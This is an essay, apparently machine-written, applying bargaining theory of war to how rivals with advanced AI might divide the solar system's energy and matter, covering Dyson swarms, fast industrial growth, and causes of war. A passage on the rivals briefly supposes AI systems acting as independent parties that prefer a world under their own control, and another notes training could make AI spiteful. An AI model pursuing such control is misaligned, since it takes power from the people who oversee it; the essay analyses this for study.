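# Bargaining or war over the solar system between rivals with advanced AI

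## What is being divided, and between whom

Bargaining over the solar system is the problem of how rivals with advanced AI would divide the Sun's energy and the matter of the planets and asteroids, and whether they would do so by agreement or by force. Two literatures bear on it. Political scientists who work on the rationalist theory of war ask why rational opponents would ever fight, when war destroys things both sides value and some deal should therefore leave both better off. Researchers who study the long-run effects of AI ask how fast an economy could grow once machines do all the work, and some think it could outgrow the Earth within a few decades. If they are right, rivals will fairly soon have to divide resources that have no owner and are covered by very few rules.

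### The Sun and the matter around it

The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, almost all of which goes into empty space. Earth catches about one part in two billion of that, or 1.7 × 10^17 watts, and humanity uses energy equal to about a hundredth of one per cent of what Earth catches. The Sun's output is therefore about twenty trillion times what humanity uses now.

Catching a large part of the Sun's light would require a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. The solid shell that people often picture is a different structure and would be much harder to build. *How to Build a Dyson Swarm*, a Space.com article, describes satellites, habitats and collectors that circle the star like a net and pass power to one another wirelessly. In another version, millions of mirrors focus the light onto a smaller number of collectors.

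The amount of material the collectors need depends on how thin engineers can make them. Kurzgesagt, an animated science studio, put it at about 10^20 tonnes in the source notes to a video on the subject. That is about 2.7 kilograms per square metre, spread over a sphere with a radius a little more than a third of Earth's distance from the Sun. Mercury has a mass of 3.3 × 10^20 tonnes, the Moon 7.3 × 10^19, and the whole main asteroid belt only about 2.4 × 10^18. Most plans begin by taking Mercury apart because, at that weight, the Moon has too little material and the asteroids would supply only about a fortieth of what is needed.

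If the collectors weighed a tenth as much, a complete swarm would need only a seventh of the Moon's mass. Even a partial swarm would give its owner an enormous advantage. One that caught a thousandth of the Sun's light would collect about two million times as much as falls on the Earth, and even with the heavy collectors it would use only about four per cent of the asteroid belt.

### How industry could get there within decades

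Human crews could not build anything of this size, so the argument that it could be done in decades depends on machines that mine, smelt and assemble more machines. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave the best-known worked example, and his talk *The far future of intelligent life* lists the assumptions. The process starts with a seed of one square kilometre of solar collectors on Mercury's surface. The machines need five years to dig up material, lift it into orbit and get useful power from it. Half the material is usable, a tenth of the launch energy goes into lifting it, and the collectors convert a third of the sunlight into power. Armstrong guessed that the world could build the seed in fifteen years if everybody wanted to.

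So small a seed is enough because the swarm can grow a thousandfold every five years. In constant sunlight at Mercury's distance, one square kilometre of these collectors yields about 3 gigawatts. Getting a kilogram clear of Mercury's gravity takes about 9 megajoules, or 90 at 10% efficiency, so five years of that power lifts around five million tonnes. Half of that mass, made into collectors of 2.7 kilograms per square metre, covers about a thousand square kilometres. At that rate, the swarm would surround the Sun after five or six five-year rounds. This is a best case because it leaves out the energy for smelting and manufacture. The Space.com article gives roughly fifty years for Armstrong's scheme, while IFLScience's *Humanity could make our own Dyson swarm* reports an estimate of 174 years for a version that uses less energy at the start.

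The self-copying machines are usually expected to come from an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI speeds up AI research and technology so much that decades of progress take years. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make this argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. They estimate that achieving a century of technological progress in ten years would require total research effort to rise 600-fold over the decade, or 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. Even in their conservative scenario, research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers.

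Better technology may not be necessary. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026) assumes no new inventions, only AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost (artificial general intelligence, or AGI) and robots for it to control. It uses the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, to calculate the fastest rate at which such an economy could copy itself if it no longer needed human workers. The economy's output doubles about once a year. With construction delays, the doubling time is still well under two years, and an economy that reinvests only half its output doubles every twenty months. Growth would start more slowly because today's economy has few robots and few of the machine tools that make them. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double the first time and two years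 the second.

Thirteen doublings of today's energy use would take all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and forty-four would take the Sun's entire output. At one doubling a year, reaching the Sun's output would take forty-four years. But Binder's tables describe American factories, and nobody has shown that factories on Mercury could keep the same pace.

### Reasons to doubt it

*The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, splits the usual story into two claims. The first is that AI will improve extremely quickly once it automates AI research, which Epoch AI finds quite plausible. The second, weaker claim is that enough brilliant AI workers could then build Dyson swarms within a few years. Almost nobody has calculated how long this would take, which depends on the difficulty of the technology as well as on how clever the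 workers are. Advocates of fast growth often point out that fruit fly populations can double in days. Epoch AI accepts this as proof that physical things can multiply that fast but considers it weak evidence about machines. It names one public attempt at a better estimate, Binder's design for a minimal solar power system that robots could build, which had an estimated doubling time on the scale of weeks.

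Armstrong and Sandberg's *Eternity in six hours* (2013), the paper behind the Mercury scheme, belongs to the older tradition of exploratory engineering, which asks what physics permits long before anyone can build it. Critics have challenged the scheme in essays such as *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, and heat is an obvious objection. Taking the whole planet apart against its own gravity requires 1.8 × 10^30 joules, or about 2 × 10^21 watts over thirty years. If the machinery wastes only as much energy as it delivers, and Mercury's surface has to radiate the waste away, the surface would glow at about 4,600 kelvin, far above the melting point of rock. At the one-tenth efficiency Armstrong himself assumes, it would be hotter than the surface of the Sun. Stretching the work to 174 years would lower the 4,600 kelvin figure only to about 3,000.

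Builders could avoid some of this with radiators in orbit, better launchers, or asteroids, which have almost no gravity. Still, I think the heat problem is a good reason to doubt the thirty-year schedule for a full swarm.

 It counts for much less against the smaller swarm that would already dwarf everything on Earth.

Other sceptics, including most economists, do not expect AGI to speed up growth very much. One Nobel laureate's widely cited estimate was that AI would add about one per cent to American output over a decade. Binder replies that this more or less assumes AI will stay at its 2023 abilities, which the last three years have made hard to defend. But as somebody who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, remarked, Binder's own analysis shows that an industrial explosion is possible and offers very little evidence about how likely it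 is. Space industry is at an early stage. Several large technology companies have announced plans for AI data centres in orbit, where solar panels get stronger and steadier sunlight, and Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) examines whether even that much makes engineering and economic sense.

### The rivals

Bargaining theory treats each side as a single actor with one set of aims and the ability to carry out its agreements. How well a real party fits that description depends on whether someone can decide for the whole party and stop its parts from making their own deals.

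Among states, the obvious rivals are the United States and China. *Strategic Trajectories*, from the Washington security think tank CSIS, credits China with three space stations, six robotic missions to the Moon and one to Mars. China first put an astronaut into orbit in 2003. The United States leads in rockets, mostly because of SpaceX, which carries out five of every six American launches according to CSET, a security and technology research centre at Georgetown University. A Forethought podcast of November 2026 discussed why SpaceX could give the United States around 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying.

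A state acts as one when its government controls what its companies sell and build. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), doubts that the United States currently does. American AI firms would compete to sell their services abroad, German factories would use those services to build robots, and the technology would spread even if the US government wanted to keep it at home. Davidson thinks a small group that seized power, with obedient AI running the government and the economy, could impose the control that a democracy lacks.

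Alliances are even less stable. Davidson imagines a hundred people with equal shares of the economy. Fifty-one of them form a trading bloc and outgrow the other forty-nine, and then nothing stops twenty-six of the winners from doing the same to the remaining twenty-five. Anyone who expects this has a reason to stay out of the first bloc. A shared ideology or promises that AI makes binding might hold the members together.

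Companies are usually better coordinated than countries, but they are subject to governments that can tax them, break them up or take them over. A company is a separate party only while its government cannot or will not do that. Davidson considers it plausible but unlikely that one company could outgrow the rest of the world. In his example, the company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and would then have to grow a trillion dollars' worth of machinery into more than the $400 trillion the rest of the world owns. Doing that in nine months would require doubling every month.

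AI systems could also be parties themselves. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that many advanced systems will behave as though they pursue goals, and that some might prefer a world under their own control. Thousands of copies of one model that shared the same goals and could coordinate would be a more unified actor than any government. Models with different goals would each be a separate rival. An AI that reliably does what a state tells it adds to that state's strength and is not a party itself.

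### Division, war or a quiet grab

There are three possible outcomes. The rivals could negotiate a division, in which each accepts a share because it prefers that share to fighting. They could go to war, on Earth or in space, and let the result set the shares. Or one side could take most of the resources while the others do nothing, realizing what this means only when they can no longer resist.

MacAskill and Moorhouse brought this last possibility to wider attention in 2025. It is easy to overlook because it involves no fighting. They compare it to the expansion of Russia, which grew from a modest state in the mid-1500s to an empire with fifty times the territory by 1900, partly because it had better weapons than its neighbours. The modern state still draws strength from that land after several political collapses. Territory in space is empty, so a country with a temporary lead in technology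 could take it without attacking anyone, or even making anyone poorer in absolute terms. If one side left its rivals all the sunlight that falls on the Earth and kept the rest of the Sun's output, it would have two billion times as much energy as they did.

Such a lead would amount to a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an advantage large enough for one side to impose its will on all others and keep doing so. Davidson asks whether a race into space could create such an advantage or only preserve one. A country with 60 per cent of the world's output might take 60 per cent of the new resources, which would leave the balance unchanged, or being first might let it take more than 90 per cent, which would give it a decisive advantage. Davidson leaves open which is right. Even if shares were proportional, he argues, a country that happened to have 90 per cent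 of world output when the race began could make a temporary lead permanent.

The contest may also be decided before anyone expands into space. Commenting on *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader guesses that Earth has so much room for growth that a leader could gain a decisive advantage without going to space at all. Another thinks that whoever starts building a Dyson swarm first has a high chance of dominating, if AGI has not already decided the contest, and that construction could start in perhaps 10 to 35 years. If the first reader is right, the important bargaining is over power on Earth, which will determine how the solar system is divided.

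The law does little to rule out seizing resources in space. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty bars states from claiming the Moon or any other celestial body as national territory, but states disagree about whether the ban covers ore or water once somebody has extracted it. The United States, for one, lets its citizens own what they mine.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think clearer rules would be useful because, if a grab plainly broke international law, other countries would be more likely to step in while they still could. Stepping in might mean war, and Davidson deliberately set aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop one from pulling ahead. A government that expects to lose everything to a quiet grab has to work out what it could win by fighting and what the leading country would concede to avoid a war.

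## Why a peaceful division usually beats war

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why two governments that can both foresee the losses from a war do not agree on the division they expect it to produce and keep what the fighting would have used up.

Both sides can expect to gain by fighting and still do worse than they would under some deal. Historians often reply that leaders wanted many wars because they thought the gamble was worth the losses. Fearon accepts that leaders may think this way but denies that it explains war, because an explanation also has to identify what kept the two sides from that deal.

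### The bargaining range

The argument rests on four premises. Side A has some true probability p of winning a war, and the winner takes the prize. Whoever wins, fighting causes losses of a to A and b to B, measured as shares of the prize. Neither side seeks risk, so each likes a sure half of the prize at least as much as an even chance of all or nothing. Finally, the rivals can split the prize into shares of any size.

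A's war value, which is what A expects from fighting after its costs, is then p − a. B wins with probability 1 − p, so B's war value is 1 − p − b, and B will accept any deal that gives A no more than p + b. Every share for A between p − a and p + b therefore beats war for both sides. This interval is the bargaining range, and its width is a + b, the amount that war would waste.

Suppose A and B are rivals for a prize worth 100. If they fight, A has a 60 per cent chance of winning it, and each side loses 10 by fighting. A then expects 60 − 10 = 50 from war and B expects 40 − 10 = 30, a total of 80, whereas a deal lets them share the full 100. Neither has a reason to fight if A's share is between 50 and 70. If A grew strong enough to have a 70 per cent chance of winning, that range would move to between 60 and 80 and stay just as wide.

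The formula does not determine which point in the range the sides will choose. Fearon also works through a case in which A takes what it wants and B must fight or accept it, which is the simplest form of the quiet grab. If A knows B's war value, it takes 70 and leaves B 30, which is no more than B could expect from war. A could take everything only if B's war value were zero or less, for example if B had a 5 per cent chance of winning and a war still cost it 10.

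### When machines do the fighting

If robots replace soldiers, the premise that war is costly looks less secure. Gartzke (2019), in *Blood and robots*, argues that lowering the cost of fighting will make conflicts more frequent and less decisive, especially for rich societies, where machines are cheap and people value lives highly. The argument is theoretical, because no war without human combatants had yet been fought. In the worked example, cutting each side's cost from 10 to 1 shrinks the range from 50–70 to 59–61. If only A's cost falls, the range becomes 59–70, because A would now accept no less than 59, while B would still give up as much as 70 to avoid a war.

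Cheap weapons can do expensive damage. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) describes how armed forces use low-cost unmanned systems, often built from commercial parts, to destroy tanks, air defences and ships that cost orders of magnitude more. A Dyson swarm, with its enormous area of thin collectors, would be an extreme example of such a target. Gartzke argues that a society on Earth that loses its industry and infrastructure suffers badly even if nobody dies, and that an enemy that can no longer hurt soldiers will look for something else to hurt, probably civilians. He therefore expects that wars that begin as "costless" will tend not to stay that way.

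*Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a dissertation from the think tank RAND, modelled a confrontation between major powers over a third country. It found that autonomous weapons might make war more likely by improving the odds of success, lowering the economic cost or raising the political benefit. None of these effects is guaranteed, and robotic weapons made no significant difference to Russian public support for intervention in the scenario tested. In Fearon's terms, lower costs shrink the bargaining range, while better odds for one side only shift it, provided both sides know about the improvement.

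### A prize that grows a thousandfold

The costs a and b are shares of the prize, so they shrink if the prize grows and the damage from war stays the same. Suppose each side still loses 10 units in a war, but the prize has grown from 100 units to 100,000. Each cost is now 0.01 per cent of the prize, and the range runs from 59.99 to 60.01 per cent. A peaceful deal still saves the same 20 units, but the rivals have almost no room to disagree about A's chance of winning. When the range was 20 points wide, they could disagree by nearly 20 percentage points and still find a division that both preferred to war. Now a disagreement of 0.02 points is enough to rule out any such division.

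Growth in the prize also makes weak rivals more willing to fight. The side with a 5 per cent chance of winning would have let A take the whole prize of 100, because fighting was worth −5. With 100,000 at stake, fighting is worth 4,990, so the weak side would rather go to war than accept nothing. A leader who wants to take the prize without a war has to act early, hide what it is doing or offer the weak side close to 5 per cent.

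These calculations assume that a thousand times as much energy is worth a thousand times as much to the people deciding, which is doubtful. A government that reasoned this way should risk everyone on Earth for a tiny improvement in its odds of winning the Sun's whole output, and hardly any government would. Most people care far more about surviving, and about the first comfortable share of wealth, than about the last billionfold increase. If each extra unit matters less, the losses from war stay large relative to the prize, and the risk aversion that comes with such preferences further widens the range of divisions that both sides prefer to war. That range is dangerously narrow mainly when a decision-maker wants as much energy and matter as possible, as some AI systems and followers of a few ideologies might.

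Fighting could also destroy the industry that makes the prize valuable. If a war wrecked a fifth of a prize worth 100, whoever won, A's war value would be 60 per cent of the remaining 80, or 48, and B's would be 32. Both sides would accept any division that gave A between 48 and 68. That range stays at a fifth of the prize as the prize grows, instead of shrinking as a share of it.

Which case fits space depends on how permanent the damage is. Early losses greatly reduce the later size of a self-copying industry. If machinery doubles every year, a tonne destroyed now means about a thousand tonnes missing in ten years. But the Sun would survive any war, and the industry could grow back. At that growth rate, a war that destroyed seven-eighths of all machinery would set the industry back by three years.

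The share of the prize lost to a three-year delay depends on how patient a government is. A government that values each year's output 5 per cent less than the previous year's loses about 14 per cent, which leaves a comfortable range of divisions that both sides would prefer to war. One that discounts the future by only 0.1 per cent a year loses 0.3 per cent. Patience usually helps people cooperate, but here it makes the loss from war look smaller. A war that killed much of a population would still be a heavy loss to any government that cared about its people, however patient, because nobody can replace the dead.

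### Peace costs something too

Fearon's 1995 calculation leaves out the cost of keeping the peace. Rivals who do not trust each other pay for armies in peacetime, and this can cost more than fighting. If A and B each had to spend 12 out of the prize of 100 to keep the peace, they would have only 76 left to share. They jointly expect 80 from a war that ended the need for arms, so no division would satisfy both.

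Coe and Dalton (2023), in *Arming Costs Humanity More Than War*, estimate that arming cost humanity at least three times as much as war between 1960 and 2008. They counted battle deaths and wartime spending, priced each life at 150 times the income per person of the victim's country, and scaled up the total using the few wars whose full costs had been estimated. They deliberately chose a scaling that overstates the cost of war, which strengthens their conclusion that arming cost more. But the period included no general war between great powers, and a single one could reverse the result.

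*Trade Interdependence, Arming and the Choice between War and Peace* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2025) compares war with peaceful settlement when two countries claim the same resource. War destroys things and stops trade, but it secures the winner's gains and ends spending on arms. A peaceful settlement preserves trade, but the countries have to renegotiate it later under the threat of war. The temptation to fight would be stronger in space if victory brought a decisive strategic advantage, since the winner might never need to arm again. Fighting could also become more tempting if an arms race took a fixed share of a fast-growing economy, because spending on arms would grow with the economy while the losses from one war may not.

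The obvious remedy is for both sides to cut their arms equally, which Coe and Dalton note need not change the balance between them. But according to Fearon's *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018), states can cooperate by restraining military competition only up to the point at which one of them would do better by attacking. How much rivals in space would have to spend on arms therefore depends on how well they can monitor each other and how fast a cheat could strike.

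### Leaders who gain while others pay

So far each side has been a single actor that both collects the gains and bears the losses. In *Political Bias and War*, the economists Jackson and Morelli drop this assumption. They define a leader's political bias as the leader's share of the gains from war divided by the leader's share of the losses. A leader with a bias of 1 is unbiased and weighs war as the whole country would. Two unbiased leaders who can pay each other and keep their promises never fight, for the same reason as in Fearon's argument.

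With biased leaders, the guarantee disappears. In one of their examples, two countries each have wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning. War costs each of them 10, and the winner takes 40 from the loser, so on average a country loses 10 by fighting. A leader with a bias of 3 triples the expected gain of 20 to 60, subtracts the expected losses of 30, and values war at 30. An unbiased opponent can still buy this leader off with a payment of 10, the most it is willing to pay. If both leaders have a bias of 3, both want war and no payment can prevent it.

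A very valuable prize also makes it matter much more who decides whether to fight. By Jackson and Morelli's formula, a leader in an even contest between equally rich countries starts to want war when bias exceeds 1 plus twice the ratio of war's cost to its gain. In the example, that threshold is 1.5. If the cost relative to the gain fell to a thousandth of its earlier level, the threshold would be 1.0005, and almost any leader who stood to gain a little more than he risked would cross it.

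Citizens cannot be relied on to prevent this, because a belligerent leader can benefit them. In the same example, the country whose leader has a bias of 3 collects 10 from its unbiased neighbour without a war. When both countries can choose their leaders' bias in Jackson and Morelli's model, at least one always picks a biased leader. If the countries are also unsure how much a war would gain them, this strategy sometimes leads to war.

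There is some direct evidence that politicians respond to what they personally stand to lose. *No Kin in the Game* (McGuirk, Hilger and Miller) compared members of the US Congress who had draft-age sons with members who had draft-age daughters during the conscription wars of the twentieth century. Those with sons were 7 to 11 percentage points less likely to vote for conscription, and their support recovered once the son was too old to serve. Voting on a draft is different from deciding to start a war, but an army of machines would remove this restraint because it would put no legislator's son at risk.

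It is less clear that concentrating power makes leaders more biased toward war. A small group that owned an entire automated economy would bear any loss of its own factories in a war and keep any it took from its rival, so by Jackson and Morelli's measure it would be nearly unbiased about property. It might still disregard the lives of everyone else.

### Spite and a taste for gambling

The range also depends on what the sides want. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Jesse Clifton applies Fearon's theory to advanced AI systems and lists preferences that shrink the range. A spiteful agent gains something from its rival's losses, which offsets part of its own losses from war. An unforgiving agent would rather punish its opponent indefinitely than settle for less than it demanded.

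In the example with a prize of 100, suppose each side counts every unit its rival loses as half a unit gained. A now refuses any share below about 56.7, and B refuses any deal that gives A more than about 63.3. The range of deals both sides would accept shrinks from 20 points to less than 7. If each side cares about its rival's losses as much as about its own gains, the range closes to the single point 60. This can happen without hatred, because two governments that care only about which of them is ahead have exactly these preferences. A race for decisive strategic advantage encourages people to think that way.

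Clifton considers pure spite and complete unforgivingness unlikely but worries about milder versions. Training that rewards an AI system for outscoring its opponents, whatever its own score, could teach it to sacrifice its own results to hurt them.

A taste for gambling can eliminate the bargaining range altogether. For example, if A values a share at its square, half the prize is worth only a quarter as much to it as the whole. With a 60 per cent chance of winning and war losses equal to a tenth of the whole prize's value to it, A would need a guaranteed share of about 71 per cent to forgo war. B will offer no more than 70 per cent. Fearon compares such a leader to a compulsive gambler, who keeps betting until the state is gone, and suggests Hitler as a possible exception to the rule that leaders are not like this. The comparison is less reassuring about a new AI system than about people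 who have held power for a long time, because the AI has no such record.

No division satisfies a ruler whose goal is to wipe out another people or faith, as Jackson and Morelli (2009) point out in *The Reasons for Wars*. They also warn against taking religious language at face value. The Thirty Years' War began amid religious division, but the parties also wanted territory and autonomy, and in 1648 they reached a settlement that mixed Catholics and Protestants within the same territories. Rivals with opposed ideologies about the future of the solar system might similarly find that each mostly wants enough of it to live by its own ideas.

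### Anarchy and what it leaves unexplained

The lack of an authority above states, which political scientists call anarchy, leaves rivals free to fight but does not explain why they would choose to. People often treat anarchy as the cause of war, and Fearon quotes the theorist Kenneth Waltz's version: "war occurs because there is nothing to prevent it." Space seems to fit this description, since no court or police force could make a great power give back an asteroid. Even there, a deal inside the bargaining range would leave both rivals better off than fighting.

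Fearon leaves three causes standing, each of which can keep rational rivals from a deal even though war is wasteful:

- **Private information.** Each side knows things about its own strength or willingness to fight that the other does not, and has a reason to exaggerate or hide them. If both are certain of winning the prize of 100 at a cost of 10, each demands at least 90.
- **Commitment problems.** Both sides want the deal, but one of them will later have a reason to break it, and nobody can make it keep its word. This is where anarchy does its damage.
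- **Indivisible stakes.** The prize cannot be split, or loses its worth when split, so no available division falls inside the range.

Fearon finds the last cause, indivisibility, the least convincing because states can usually add money or concessions on other issues, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana and Alaska. Rivals could also draw lots for something they cannot split, though Clifton notes that the loser would have to be bound to accept the result. The political scientist Robert Powell later argued that indivisibility is therefore really a commitment problem. People can measure and share most of the solar system's energy and ore, so any trouble is more likely to come from particular sites.

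Jackson and Morelli add two causes to the list, biased leaders and bargaining among many parties. When many parties bargain, some coalition can always gain by overturning any proposed agreement. Davidson's hundred people face this second problem, because their winning bloc of fifty-one could itself split.

Fearon concedes that secrecy and anarchy cannot by themselves explain why one dispute ends in war and another does not, because both are always present and wars are rare. Explaining a particular war also requires factors that vary between disputes, such as how much damage war would do compared with the value of what is disputed, and how quickly the balance of power is shifting.

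## Hidden strength and hidden aims

So far we have assumed that A and B know each other's strength and what a war would cost. Real rivals know their own position better than anyone else does. The historian Geoffrey Blainey held that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. If both are optimistic enough, for example because each is certain of winning, no division will satisfy both.

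Fearon accepts this but thinks the disagreement needs explaining. Two rational governments with the same information should reach the same estimate. If their information differs, each should realise that its estimate leaves out the other's secrets. They could then pool what they know, agree on the odds and find a deal that both prefer to fighting. Private information therefore causes war only if something stops them from sharing it, and the most obvious obstacle is that each can gain by bluffing.

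### The gamble on a low offer

Suppose A makes B one offer, and B either accepts it or goes to war. A does not know whether B is weak, with a 30 per cent chance of winning, or strong, with a 60 per cent chance. If the prize is worth 100 and war costs each side 10, a weak B expects 20 from war and a strong B expects 50.

An offer of 50 is always safe, and leaves A with 50. An offer of 20 satisfies only a weak B. If B is weak, A keeps 80, which is 30 more than with the safe offer. If B is strong, it fights, and A expects 40 − 10 = 30, which is 20 less. The low offer is therefore better for A on average if A thinks B is more than 40 per cent likely to be weak. At 50 per cent, the low offer is worth 55 on average, so A makes it and accepts an even chance of war.

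Fearon proves a more general version, in which B's cost of fighting can take any value within a range. If A's own costs are small enough, its best demand carries some risk of war.

The gamble becomes much more tempting as war does less damage. If the damage to each side fell from 10 to 1, A would lose only 2 by guessing wrong and would still gain 30 by guessing right. A would then make the low offer if it saw even a 7 per cent chance that B was weak. The gamble also becomes more tempting if the prize grows while the damage from war stays the same.

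### Why rivals cannot simply ask

A learns nothing if B announces that it is strong, because a weak B gains 30 if A believes this and so would make the same announcement. Fearon shows that when announcements don't themselves affect payoffs, A makes the same demand whatever B announces, and the risk of war does not change.

In July 1914, Russian officials warned Germany that they would not tolerate an attack on Serbia. The German foreign secretary had already told his ambassador in London to expect "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The German chancellor hid how firmly he was backing Austria so that Germany would not look like the aggressor, and he therefore avoided asking Britain directly what it would do.

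Governments can make their statements more convincing by backing them with actions that carry a burden or risk, such as mobilising troops, building weapons, signing alliances or staking their reputation at home. But a weak B gains more from looking strong than a strong B does, so a display that is equally hard on both does not show that B is strong. The display has to be one that a weak side would not dare to copy. Actions that run a real risk of war meet that test very well, which is why a rational government may choose them.

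A government may also fight to influence others who are watching. Fearon suggests that a small nation sometimes fights a losing war to show that it would be hard to subdue. If many rivals were dividing the solar system, one might fight over an asteroid of little value for the same reason.

### Secrets worth more than a deal

Some secrets lose their value when the enemy learns them. In 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff thought his country had an even chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan knew far more about both armies. It would have achieved little by telling the Russians that its troops were good, because they had no reason to believe it. Explaining how it planned to win would have made winning less likely.

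Lindsey (2015) argues in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* that this can lead to war even when honest proof is easy to give. One example of such proof comes from Munfordville, Kentucky, in 1862. Wilder, the Union commander there, refused several demands to surrender because anyone could claim to have an overwhelming force. He then asked to see the Confederate force. A Confederate general rode with him along the lines, and after counting the guns, Wilder surrendered without another battle.

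The ride worked because seeing the guns did not help Wilder to resist them. Suppose instead that a strong B owes its 60 per cent chance of winning to a secret weapon, and that A could counter the weapon if it knew about it, cutting B's chance to 35 per cent. If B reveals the weapon, A expects 65 − 10 = 55 from war and will concede no more than 45. If B keeps quiet, it expects 50 from fighting, so it has no reason to reveal the weapon. The same holds for any secret whose exposure would lower B's chance of winning by more than 20 points, the two sides' combined losses from war.

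Lindsey also finds that overestimating a rival can lead to war. A side that fears an attack that is not coming will spread its forces too thinly, and its rival may prefer fighting it to correcting its mistake. In 1943 the Allies tricked Germany into guarding Greece, which they had no realistic plan to attack, and this made Sicily easier to take.

Green and Long argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* that states are more likely to show a secret capability when it can be duplicated and when they doubt that the rival could counter it. A very large robot army is therefore a better candidate for disclosure than a flaw in a rival's software, which the rival can repair as soon as it knows. According to CSIS's *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, states in a crisis can use such disclosures to take the place of military action, to lower the risk when both sides are threatening war, and to make up for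 weakness on the battlefield.

### What rivals in space could hide

Satellites can photograph a data centre, but the pictures don't show what an unreleased AI model running inside it can do. Owners can also be wrong about what they have kept secret. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* gives the example of Volt Typhoon, a hacking operation that had been inside critical American infrastructure for years before it was discovered in 2023. A government could enter a crisis relying on machines its rival had already sabotaged.

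Weapons are easier to judge once somebody has used them. Nobody has fought a war over solar collectors or mines in space, so generals would have to rely on their own secret trials and might not even agree on whether the weapons favour the attacker.

Telescopes may make large factories in space hard to hide, but they cannot show how fast an owner plans to expand. Suppose two rivals start with equal industry. A doubles its industry every eighteen months and assumes B does the same, but B has a design that lets it double every twelve. After six years, B has four times as much industry as A. In the first year or so, when a deal would be easiest to reach, the gap would be small enough for A to overlook.

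How much a government values distant resources may be the hardest of these things for a rival to discover. Suppose both sides agree that B has a 40 per cent chance of winning a war. If B wants as much energy as it can get, it might count the damage from war as 5 per cent of the prize and reject any offer below 35 per cent. If it mainly wants to be safe on Earth, it might count the same damage as 30 per cent and accept 10. If A counts its own damage as 10 per cent, it does better on average by offering 10 than 35 once it thinks there is more than a 37.5 per cent chance that B mainly wants safety. If A makes the low offer and is wrong about B, war can break out even though the two sides agree about their relative strength, which is Fearon's answer to Blainey.

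States have bought, sold, defended and abandoned territory on Earth for centuries, and a rival can learn from that record what they care about, but no such record exists for Mercury. Fearon's reading of history also suggests that hidden aims matter more than hidden strength. If hidden strength often mattered, leaders who met firm resistance should have concluded that their rival was stronger than they had thought. Fearon knew of no clear case of this in any crisis, though leaders very often revised their view of a rival's willingness to fight.

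### Why AI strength is hard to measure

Rivals may have more to hide, or at least to misjudge, when their strength depends on AI. The philosopher Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that AI abilities are unusually hard to estimate. Researchers often test models with multiple-choice questions, and there is no obvious way to turn a score into a chance of winning a war. AI systems develop strategies that no programmer wrote, so their designers have little insight into how they will pursue a goal. The systems often behave unpredictably in situations unlike their training, and there are no earlier wars against them to learn from.

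Goldstein writes about a war between AI and humanity, and some of his reasons depend on how different the two sides are. He points out that AI systems might be immune to biological weapons, might care little about territory, and could make decisions within nanoseconds. Rival governments would be much more alike, since both would have cities and factories to lose and both would use AI. If they used similar models to study the same evidence, they might even agree more often than governments do today.

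The trouble with test scores and unpredictable behaviour applies here too, because a government has to judge its rival's AI as well as its own. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, apply this to the United States and China. They argue that AI, unlike planes or missiles, "escapes easy counting", and that assessments of it are imprecise and often wrong. They conclude that two sides might go to war, each believing it had a good chance of winning.

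But something that is hard to measure need not cause disagreement, as Goldstein recognises. Uncertainty about an AI's strength does not prevent a bargain if its owner is as uncertain as the enemy. Suppose neither side knows whether B's AI gives B a 30 or a 60 per cent chance of winning, and both think the two equally likely. B then expects 45 − 10 = 35 from war, so A offers 35 and B accepts.

The danger comes from private information, and a government can test its own models far more thoroughly than its rival's. Suppose A thought B's chance of winning might be 15 or 75 per cent, and B knew which. A low offer would gain A 60 points if B was weak and lose it 20 if B was strong, so A would make that offer if it thought the chance that B was weak was above 25 per cent. Goldstein expects bluffing to have a larger effect when there is already this much uncertainty.

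He suggests better tests of the abilities that matter in war, more research into how AI systems work internally, and war games that include these systems. These would help rival states only if both could see the results. But detailed results might show an enemy where to strike, unless it were somehow bound not to misuse them.

Openness can also make a race more dangerous. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* models states that can neglect safety to win. In this model, states compete less when they learn that they are far apart, but cut safety drastically when they learn that they are close. Public information is still less risky than private information unless a small lead greatly improves the chance of victory, which could easily be the case in a race for decisive strategic advantage.

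### What fighting reveals

A side can bluff in negotiations but cannot fake the result of a battle. Slantchev's *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations* (2003) concludes that a war caused by disagreement over strength ends once the opponents have learned enough about each other. Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem*, thinks private information is therefore a poor explanation for long wars. Wars between states from 1816 to 1985 lasted about fifteen months on average, but seventy of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. After five years, fighters usually have a good idea of each other's abilities, tactics and determination.

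*Armed Conflict Bargaining* (Fearon and Jin 2021) models a government that makes offers to rebels while fighting them. If the rebels hide only their costs, the war is very short. The government improves a rejected offer at once, the rebels know this and hold out, and the two soon settle. If the rebels hide their military strength, the war can last for years. Rebels who accept a modest offer reveal that they are weak, and the government can then go back to war for better terms. Weak rebels therefore refuse, and the fighting continues without serious offers until events on the battlefield change the government's mind.

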